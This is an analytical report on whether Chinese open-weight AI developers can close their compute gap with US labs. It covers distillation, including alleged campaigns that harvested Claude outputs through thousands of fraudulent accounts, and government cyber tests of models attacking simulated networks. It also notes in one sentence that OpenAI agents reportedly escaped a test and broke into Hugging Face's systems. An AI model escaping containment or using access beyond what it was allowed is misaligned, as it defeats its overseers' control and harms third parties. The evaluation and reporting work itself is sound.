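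Ho doubts that poorer developers can invent faster than rich ones. Testing whether an idea works at scale takes compute, which is why experiments dominate research budgets. Rich companies can also hire better researchers. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the American companies still pay about twice as much after adjusting for living costs. Modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google.

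Some methods also work better for developers who already have more compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Most of the remaining gain came from changes that save more compute at larger scales. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than its predecessor to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating from their results, they attributed 88% of the gains they could explain (on a logarithmic scale) to the Transformer and a better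 balance between model size and data.

They conclude that algorithmic progress has favoured developers with more compute. But their largest model had only 29 million parameters, so applying this result to frontier models requires a large extrapolation. The conclusion also applies more to university groups than to Moonshot, which trains at a large enough scale to use nearly every algorithmic improvement that OpenAI can.

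Days after K3's launch, Lambert called Chinese companies "far more capital efficient" than American ones. In February, Lambert had said they were probably only slightly more efficient. Lambert's reasons include lower pay and, until recently, fewer customers to serve, which left more chips for training. Both help a company do more training on a small budget without better algorithms.

### Copying methods that work

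A developer that copies its rivals can skip the experiments they ran to find out what works. It needs people who can understand the papers, hire from the right companies and work out what nobody has published, though sometimes knowing that something can be done is enough to reproduce it.

Ho gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew only the outline of its design built a rival, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. RoseTTAFold used roughly half the training compute and scored 80.3% on a standard measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.2%. Reasoning models spread in a similar way after OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and several companies had their own versions within months. Epoch AI estimates that one of these, DeepSeek-R1, took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Its guess for o1 is ten times that, though OpenAI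 has published nothing to confirm it.

Even perfect copying would leave a delay. If a new training run takes three months, the leader has three more months to improve. Copying also doesn't remove the need for experiments, since MiniMax and Z.ai still spend several times as much on other research computing as on final runs. Ho cites economic research in which a 10% rise in related firms' research spending raised a company's own market value by 2% to 3%. Market value is a poor proxy for training efficiency, but the figure doesn't suggest an effect large enough to offset a tenfold gap.

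Richer companies can copy too, and open releases make it easy. A developer that publishes its weights and methods therefore gives up part of any lead its research has gained. Kimi Delta Attention closely resembles Gated DeltaNet, a method from late 2024 that academics helped develop. Lambert traces related designs through Alibaba's Qwen models, Nvidia's Nemotron and the American research model Olmo Hybrid. Anthropic and OpenAI can read Moonshot's technical reports while keeping their own from Moonshot.

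### How distillation works and what it saves

Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. In its original form, the student learns to match the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token. A company's API does not reveal those probabilities, so a rival collects prompts, sends them to the teacher, discards the bad answers, and trains the student to predict the good ones token by token.

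The best public evidence comes from DeepSeek, which distilled its own R1 into smaller models by Alibaba and Meta. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the students based on Alibaba's Qwen models trained on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared with R1. They learned from written outputs, as a rival's students would, although a note in Ho's essay describes the method as matching probabilities. At around 5,000 tokens each, the examples total 4 billion tokens. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on them once takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which costs less than $2,000 at the rental prices used earlier.

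Ho reports how well the student models did on three tests. AIME is a mathematics competition for strong American school pupils, MATH is a collection of easier competition problems, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
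| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion-parameter student scored fairly close to R1, which has 671 billion parameters in total. The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH but only a little over a third of its score on AIME. Its 33.8% on GPQA is not far above the 25% expected from guessing, since each question has four options.

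Distillation also produced better small models than reinforcement learning alone. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares average scores from two companies' tests. In DeepSeek's, the distilled model scored 71.55 and the model trained only with reinforcement learning scored 58.45. In Mistral's, the distilled model led by much less, 60.71 to 58.91.

How much compute distillation saves depends on what the developer wants. By Ho's reading of the R1 results, distillation improved GPQA scores as much as a several-fold increase in pre-training compute would have, and MATH scores as much as an increase of hundreds of times or more. Broad ability is harder to transfer. Olmo 3, a fully open American model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. OpenAI's "mini" models, distilled from its larger ones,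 are probably several times smaller, and people who compared answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge. Ho guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed for broad ability several-fold and helps poorer developers more than either of the other routes.

Rich companies also benefit from distillation. They distil their own large models all the time, and some learn from Chinese ones. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American start-up Thinking Machines used outputs from Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its model Inkling. But the leader gains least, because a company cannot distil from a rival that is behind it in everything.

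### The campaigns against Claude

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting Claude's outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of ordinary customers.

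Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through IP addresses, request metadata and signs in the infrastructure behind them. In some cases, other companies confirmed seeing the same activity on their own platforms. The metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax while it was still collecting data. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers. It also had Claude grade answers, which is useful for reinforcement learning.

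Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert's response to the accusation, assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Applied to each company, that gives these volumes:

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically acceptable answers to sensitive questions | 1.5–4 billion |
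| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agents and tool use, coding, data analysis, vision | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use | 130–325 billion |

MiniMax's tokens would cost $2 million to $5 million at the $15 per million that Moonshot charges for K3's output, less than 4% of what MiniMax spent on research compute in a year. Lambert thinks Moonshot's and MiniMax's token volumes could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. For comparison, Olmo 3 used 20 billion tokens at the stage where such data would be used.

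Lambert calls DeepSeek's share negligible. The amount of data may have been enough to matter, since models trained on R1's outputs improved greatly with 4 billion tokens. But DeepSeek divided its requests among several purposes and already had a good reasoning model, so the benefit may still have been small.

None of the three companies appears to have published a reply. Anthropic, which competes with them and supports export controls, used the episode to argue for those controls, claiming that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The number of exchanges cannot establish that claim, because it shows how much the companies collected but gives little indication of how much they used or how much their models improved as a result.

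On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, made a more specific claim about Kimi K3: "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). He also called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Lambert replies in *How distillation is used today* that Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect on K3, though it could help later models.

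The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points to indirect evidence for the accusation that K3 learned from Claude. British and American government testers found K3 much weaker than the best closed models at offensive hacking, although it is close to them on general benchmarks. Anthropic's filters block most such requests, so a model that learned from Claude would have seen few examples. This could explain the gap, but so could Moonshot giving hacking less attention. Three months later, K3.1 Pro did far better than K3 on Moonshot's own hacking test, despite the cuts to its training data. Whatever the cause of K3's weakness, Moonshot could close much of the gap without Claude's help on hacking.

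### What a student still has to do for itself

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distillation gets too much credit for Chinese progress in AI. Developers use a teacher model's answers mostly to get a student model started on a kind of task. The large gains come afterwards, from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check. At that stage the student has to learn from its own attempts, because another model's attempts do not show the training software which of the student's behaviors to strengthen.

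DeepSeek showed that developers can skip the initial examples of reasoning. It trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly from a pre-trained model. R1-Zero learned to check its own work, though its answers were hard to read and switched between languages. The essay adds that American companies pay human experts billions of dollars to write out solutions, and that Chinese companies could hire their own experts but distil because it is cheaper. Zyphra also distils from other companies' models, so the author knows the practice at first hand and has an interest in defending it.

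*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) calls distillation economical and effective for small models, but says that further progress may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. Moonshot AI also used reinforcement learning in K3's post-training. It trained specialist models for general, agentic and coding tasks, at three levels of reasoning effort, and then distilled its own specialist models into one.

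Lambert reports that the leading open projects have struggled to switch to stronger teacher models, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works best. If so, a developer may not need the newest Claude as a teacher and could legally use a good open-weight model instead.

Ho counts among the limits of distillation that closed developers could keep their best models to themselves or sell them only to selected customers. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects only a temporary setback, which would hurt independent start-ups most because large companies have data of their own, such as ByteDance's videos. Withholding models would probably slow a start-up like Moonshot more than a large company like Alibaba, without stopping either. Lambert doubts that any leading company would give up its API, because too many customers want one.

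### Whether a tenfold gap can close

Ho concludes that developers with a tenth of the compute probably cannot fully make up for the shortfall, though the evidence is limited. Distillation makes the gap several times smaller, but richer and poorer developers copy each other, and richer ones may have an advantage in inventing new methods.

This conclusion seems a little too pessimistic for a developer content to follow. After seven months, a follower with a tenth of its rival's compute would still need 3.5 times as much compute as it has to match the rival's original model, and a several-fold saving from distillation could cover that. But combined savings are usually smaller than the product of the individual savings. When Gundlach and colleagues combined improvements that should together have given a 21.7-fold gain, they got a 7.9-fold gain. The rival may also have replaced its model by the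 time the follower matches it seven months later.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue that the gap between open and closed models widens and narrows in cycles. A closed developer finds something new and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and close in. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match the first closed reasoning model. In the current period of AI agents, they took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues say the catch-up time halves in each period, but this overstates the drop, since 6 months is well over half of 8.5. They note that K3 outscored Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks, but they still prefer Fable for daily work.

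Their view is compatible with Ho's, because they measure how long followers take to match the first model of each period, while Ho asks whether followers can match the newest. Cycles help explain why followers are sometimes so close. Much of the cost of a breakthrough goes into finding out what works, and a follower can skip most of that. Between breakthroughs, everyone is scaling up known methods, and budget size matters more. K3 doesn't fit this account well, since Lambert thinks Moonshot built it by scaling known methods well. He concludes that distillation contributed at most a relatively small part.

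Moonshot's own work is a better-supported explanation for its progress than distillation. Its architecture is public, its post-training depends on its own reinforcement learning, and its training compute has probably grown about as fast as the frontier's. Distillation very likely saved it time and money on coding and agents, since Anthropic says Moonshot collected millions of exchanges with Claude in those areas.

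Catching up therefore depends largely on whether followers can keep increasing their compute. Ho thinks the gap may widen over the next two or three years, as American companies build data centres with millions of chips and export controls restrict Chinese companies. Leading companies can also make more use of their best models to speed up their own research. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said the gap between Chinese and American AI may already be growing. If the compute gap grew from tenfold to a hundredfold and everything else in the calculation stayed the same, the lag without distillation would double from about eight months to about sixteen.

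## How far open models trail the best closed ones

Estimates of the capability lag range from three to seven months, partly because researchers tested different models and skills and partly because they define the lag differently. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it, but two models rarely get exactly the same score.

### How to compute a lag

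Epoch AI measures the lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, which makes it possible to compare models evaluated on different benchmarks. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 in the data that Epoch AI published in May 2026. Closed models first passed that score on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5. The best closed models before it had scored only about 150. K2.6 came out 153 days after Gemini 3 Pro, a lag of about five months. The lag is more than six months if counted from 7 October, the release date of GPT-5 Pro, the last record holder that K2.6 beat.

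The scores are estimates, and the confidence interval for K2.6 in the May data runs from 148.4 to 159.3. If the true score is at the bottom of that range, GPT-5 had already passed it in August 2025, and the lag is over eight months. There was no lag if the score is at the top, because K2.6 was then ahead of every closed model on sale. By September, Epoch had more test results and had narrowed the interval to between 149.4 and 152.6, which is still consistent with a lag of anywhere from five to eight months.

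Comparing intervals like this overstates the uncertainty, because the errors in two models' scores are related. A misleading benchmark, for example, can push both scores the same way. Epoch therefore redraws its benchmark results at random many times, recalculates the whole scale each time, and compares the two models within each redraw. An open-weight model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the redraws. This generous rule gives an average lag of four months across every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. The average would be six months if the open-weight model's central estimate had to be higher than the closed model's.

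A daily average also includes the wait between releases. K2.6 was five months behind when it came out and more than six months behind by 28 May, because no better open-weight model had appeared.

Epoch also reports an average gap of 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. According to Epoch AI's analysis of the record scores, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points should take about seven months, nearly twice the published lag of four months. The generous rule explains much of the difference, and the rest depends on when closed models came out. The scores below come from Epoch's September data, and the lags are measured on the day of release using the stricter rule.

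| Open-weight model | Released in 2026 | ECI | When closed models passed that score | Lag | Points behind the best closed model | Those points at 14 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January | 148.2 | August 2025 (GPT-5) | 5.7 months | 6.9 | 5.9 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 151.0 | November 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 5.0 months | 7.6 | 6.5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 152.0 | November 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 6.9 months | 10.5 | 9.0 months |
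| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 157.3 | March 2026 (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 4.4 months | 5.2 | 4.4 months |

The two methods agree for K3 and differ by about two months for GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai. A yearly trend is smooth, but the record rises in jumps. Gemini 3 Pro raised it from 150.3 to 153.1 in one day. K2.6 and GLM-5.2 both scored between those values, so their lags are measured from that day, even though GLM-5.2 scored a point higher. The record also rose more slowly before September 2024, by only 6 points a year, so a given gap in points meant more than twice as many months as it does now.

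The measured lag also depends slightly on which release date is used. Moonshot launched K3 on its own service on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. K3's lag was 4.7 months based on the later date.

### Published estimates of overall ability

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months and about 7 points, which it compared to the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. The rise to four months in May 2026 is weak evidence that open-weight models were falling further behind. The earlier figure is an average over almost three years, while the later one covers five months in which only a few models led the open-weight field.

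The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests on GLM-5.2. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) concluded that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, in December 2025. Epoch's data, based on a different set of tests, show a similar lag of nearly seven months.

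The newest figure is much shorter. Raschka found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, while Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) connects these numbers with the Progress Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced in October, and reports that Ergo reached the level of Claude Fable 5. The lag of open-weight models depends heavily on one company, since it would be almost six months without Moonshot.

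Cloutier and colleagues object to measuring all of this with one set of benchmarks. They argue that each benchmark is designed around what models of its time could and could not do, which makes it too easy for later models and too hard for earlier ones. The ECI addresses this by linking benchmarks through models tested on several of them, so no single test has to cover every year. But the links are only as good as the overlap in models tested, and the resulting scale still can't show whether one point represents the same amount of useful ability in 2024 as in 2026.

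### Public tests and private ones

Epoch thinks its estimates of the gap may be too low, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones. A developer can adjust its training to raise scores on a public test, or let the questions slip into the training data, without necessarily making the model better at similar tasks it has never seen. Closed developers can do this too, but Epoch suspects that open-weight developers do it more aggressively.

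CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit that suspicion. PortBench, a private test that CAISI wrote, requires a model to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, then runs hidden tests on the new version.

| Test | Questions | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | Public | 98.6% | 97.1% | 97.1% | 100% |
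| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Public | 91.4% | 90.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | Public | 75.3% | 73.6% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | Private | 41.7% | 43.8% | 60.7% | 78.0% |

GLM-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public coding test and 36 points behind on the private one. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly worse on PortBench than Claude Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had claimed that its model's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both of which are newer.

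Tuning to public tests probably isn't the whole explanation, because PortBench is also harder, and a harder test can show differences between models that an easy one doesn't. All four models answer nearly every school mathematics question correctly, so the scores in that row would look the same whether the real gap in mathematical ability was one month or twelve.

The same problem appears in the rankings from Artificial Analysis, whose Intelligence Index combines about ten tests. K3.1 Pro scored 55 when it came out in October (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that this put it ahead of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, all on 53, and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on 58. Four days later, Artificial Analysis replaced the index with a version that gives 60% of the weight to tests with private questions or answers.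 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the gap between the best closed and best open-weight model widened from 3 points to 12. On the new version, K3.1 Pro scored 46, GPT-6 Astra scored 57 and Opus 5.5 still scored 58.

K3.1 Pro itself had not changed in those four days. But besides hiding the questions, Artificial Analysis dropped three tests, including one on long documents, and added new ones on coding and scientific research, so some of the 9 extra points may come from the choice of subjects.

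At that moment the gap was in fact 26 points, because Moonshot had not yet published K3.1 Pro's weights. The best downloadable models were GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) lists both at 32, below even Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's small models, at 36. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and the gap fell to 12 points. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, so the gap has probably grown again.

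Some private tests show hardly any gap. FrontierCode 2.0 grades a model's changes to real software projects by whether the projects' maintainers would accept them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% and K3.1 Pro 25.5%, about the same as Gemini 4 Argon's 25.7%. In July, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came second on AA-Briefcase, a fully private test of office work, with 1543 points to Claude Fable 5's 1574. If those points work like chess ratings, graders would prefer Fable's work about 54% of the time, but K3 took nearly an hour per task. EconoTimes reports that Artificial Analysis measured K3.1 Pro at 67.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, slightly above the 65.7% Moonshot reported.

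Moonshot's scores seem to hold up better than Z.ai's when somebody else writes the questions, so correcting all open-weight models' scores by the same amount would be wrong. To judge a particular model, a buyer or regulator needs results on tasks its developer has not seen.

Epoch's other reason for thinking the gap is larger than its estimates is that companies withhold some closed models for safety or commercial reasons, and Epoch can only score a model with enough public results. Its May table, for example, lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as an unreleased system without a score. Such models don't affect the lag as defined here, but they matter for predicting it. If a company already has a much stronger model, the gap can widen as soon as the company starts selling it.

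### Hacking ability

Governments have tested open-weight models most closely on cyberattacks. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The tasks covered four levels, from technical non-expert to expert. UK AISI then looked for the closed model with the most similar results. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which both came out four months before it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed like Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it.

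UK AISI also used The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. UK AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep following a long plan. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had not itself been at the cyber frontier.

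These results put the gap at four to seven months. In similar tests of models from January to September 2025, UK AISI found a gap of six to ten months. CAISI independently found that GLM-5.2 hacks about as well as Opus 4.6, which supports the four-month end. UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. UK AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

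The narrowing may not have lasted. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had ever recorded, and AISI warned that it could not tell from its findings whether open-weight models would follow. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page summarises an October study that built a version of the ECI from cyber tests alone. The best open-weight model on that index, GLM-5.3, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. An Epoch test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture also found a lag of about seven months, so longer lags on specialised skills are not limited to hacking.

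On 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot published K3's weights, the UK and US governments released the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The assessment used two tests, ExploitBench and The Last Ones. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and awards credit for each stage of an attack, from triggering a crash to running arbitrary code on the target.

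| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps completed in the simulated network, out of 32 (average) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | Not reported | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |
| ExploitBench flaws turned into full control, out of 41 | Not reported | 0 | 20 (average) |

K3 scored 32% overall on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. Two weeks earlier, CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 gave scores of 57.2% for Mythos Preview, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in that run, so the two sets of figures are only roughly comparable. Still, K3's overall score was closer to Opus 4.8's than its zero in the last row of the table suggests, because K3 often got part of the way through an attack but never finished one.

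K3 was within about five months of the best closed models in general ability but well behind them at hacking, a difference that a single average would hide. These results predate K3.1 Pro, which is much better at hacking.

The practical gap for an attacker may be smaller than the gap in these scores. The testers turned off the system-level safeguards on the American models to measure their full capabilities, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

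### Two meanings of frontier quality

People who ask whether open-weight models will reach the frontier may want to know whether those models will match the best closed models of the day. They may instead want to know when a downloadable model will reach a fixed level of ability, such as being able to break into a company's network or do a programmer's routine work.

K3 did not match the best models of July 2026, but it completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own once someone gave it access. They added that the simulation has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately planted route to the end. A real network with competent staff would be harder to attack.

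GLM-5.3 is 26 points behind Opus 5.5 on the Intelligence Index, yet Epoch found in October that it could turn security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks. It did this for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim. Open models can also become good enough for useful work while still trailing the best closed ones. Cloutier and colleagues say that GLM-5.3 and K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue, whereas almost nobody did valuable work with DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025.

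Epoch's September scores show how long it took for an open-weight model to pass some fixed levels.

| Closed model | Released | ECI | Open-weight model that passed it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | Llama 3.1-405B, July 2024 | 16 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, July 2025 | 7 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 8 months |
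| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 8 months |

These times are longer than Epoch's average lag because each runs from the release of one closed model until an open-weight model has a higher central estimate, with no allowance for near ties. The GPT-4 row is the least certain because GPT-4's score could be anywhere from 121 to 130.

If the lag stays at a few months, open-weight models will reach every level of capability that closed models reach, only that much later, and will never catch up with the best closed ones. This pattern holds only while trailing developers can keep adding compute and some developer near the frontier keeps publishing weights.

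The relative gap still matters to anyone worried about models reaching a fixed level of capability, because it determines how long defenders have to act. UK AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when network defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same abilities without the safeguards. It estimates that the lag was four to seven months in the summer of 2026, which is less time than some organisations take to install a security update.

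## Why developers release weights, and how much refusal they train in

Open-weight models stay within a few months of the frontier only because companies near it keep publishing weights that cost millions of dollars to produce. Each company also decides how much refusal training to do before release, knowing that users can undo it. A developer's fame is an unreliable guide to how restrained its models are. Some less famous developers do release less restrained models, perhaps because they have less to lose from a scandal. But Moonshot's Kimi models do about as well as Claude on standard refusal tests, and in one comparison the weakest refusals came from xAI, one of the best-known companies in the field.

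### What a developer gains by publishing

The most visible gain from releasing weights is adoption. A start-up cannot outspend OpenAI on advertising, but programmers will try a free model and build software around it. According to Xinhua, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to July 2026, the largest share of any country. By March, users had made more variants of Alibaba's models than of Google's and Meta's combined. Releasing weights does not guarantee popularity, though. CAISI found that a month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek-R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss.

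Adoption can lead to hosting revenue. Few people own machines that can run Kimi K3, so most who want it pay someone to run it for them, and Moonshot is the obvious seller. Moonshot also gave itself a head start by offering K3 only through its own service for eleven days before publishing the weights, and K3.1 Pro for twelve. It also sells an enterprise plan with data protection and separate company accounts, which a customer may pay for even when the model is free. For a cloud company such as Alibaba or Amazon, a popular free model can bring in customers who rent servers to run it.

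Publishing also helps with recruitment. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that openness earns engineers respect and attracts talent, and that keeping a model closed protects its owner only temporarily.

In China, open release also fits national policy. A statement issued at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026 called open source a vital pathway to inclusive AI development. Xinhua, the state news agency, cites foreign governments' adoption of Chinese open models. Its examples are Singapore's government-backed AI programme, which built its latest regional model on Qwen, and Malaysia, which announced in 2025 that its national AI system would run on DeepSeek. This shows that the Chinese government approves of the releases, but not that it ordered them. Baidu gave a commercial reason when it abandoned its commitment to closed models and published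 ERNIE 4.5, citing the example of DeepSeek, according to Epoch AI.

Epoch AI also lists chief executives' ideology as a motive. This motive is hard to test because executives tend to announce principles that suit their business at the time.

### What it gives up

A developer that publishes weights lets other companies sell the same model without paying to train it. If research on K3 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, Moonshot has to earn that back while competing with hosts that pay only for chips and electricity.

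Concern for reputation and enterprise customers can push a developer either toward releasing weights or away from it. A company that buys AI for customer service wants a supplier that hasn't been in the news for helping a bomber. But a bank or hospital may prefer weights it can run on its own machines, so that its records never leave the building.

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 between its stock listing in January 2026 and mid-July, although a listing might be expected to make a developer more cautious, since shareholders want a return and a scandal would immediately hurt the share price. CAISI reports that Z.ai's market value rose over the same period from $7 billion to $65 billion, about 600 times its 2025 revenue of $105 million. Investors evidently either did not mind that it was giving away its main product or valued the attention more than the lost sales.

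### Licences that protect revenue

Moonshot has kept publishing its weights but has become more restrictive about who may sell them. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under a modified MIT licence (quoted in Willison, 2026). Its only addition to the standard terms required products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently.

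Moonshot no longer calls the K3 licence a modified MIT licence. A company that sells K3 as a cloud service and has revenue of more than $20 million a year must now sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Under the previous licence, the revenue threshold was twelve times higher, and large hosts only had to display the model's name. Interconnected calls the new figure "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

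The new condition is aimed at companies that would host K3 in competition with Moonshot AI. Researchers can still run the model, and companies can still build it into their own products. Moonshot AI also released six pieces of supporting software from the same project, including tools that speed up training, under the permissive MIT and Apache licences, so other developers can use them to build their own models.

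MiniMax went further. According to the technology site BestHub, the licence for its M2.7 model bars all commercial use without written permission, and counts paid services built on modified versions as commercial. MiniMax went public in January 2026, so pressure from shareholders may have contributed, but Moonshot tightened its terms without being listed. All of these terms protect revenue and have no effect on what the models will answer.

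### Companies that publish some models and keep others

Alibaba has alternated between open and closed releases. It published the weights of many Qwen models, then offered Qwen 3.6-Plus only through its API. In April 2026, Epoch AI saw signs that the company was moving towards closed releases. In July, within days of Moonshot publishing K3, Alibaba promised to release the weights of Qwen3.8. The promise seems more likely to stem from competition for attention than from a change of principle.

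In August 2026, Z.ai slowed a release for safety reasons for the first time. It had specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, and the training worked well enough to worry the company. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and gave early access only to selected security partners. Three days later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that some of OpenAI's own agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems a few weeks before. By October, anyone could download GLM-5.3. The delay gave defenders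 some time, but far less than the four to seven months that UK AISI gives as the usual lead.

Meta is the best test of whether ideology motivates developers to release weights. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in the essay *Open Source AI is the Path Forward* that open models protect users' privacy, become safer because many people examine them, and improve through the work of outside developers. But in April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new AI laboratory, without the weights.

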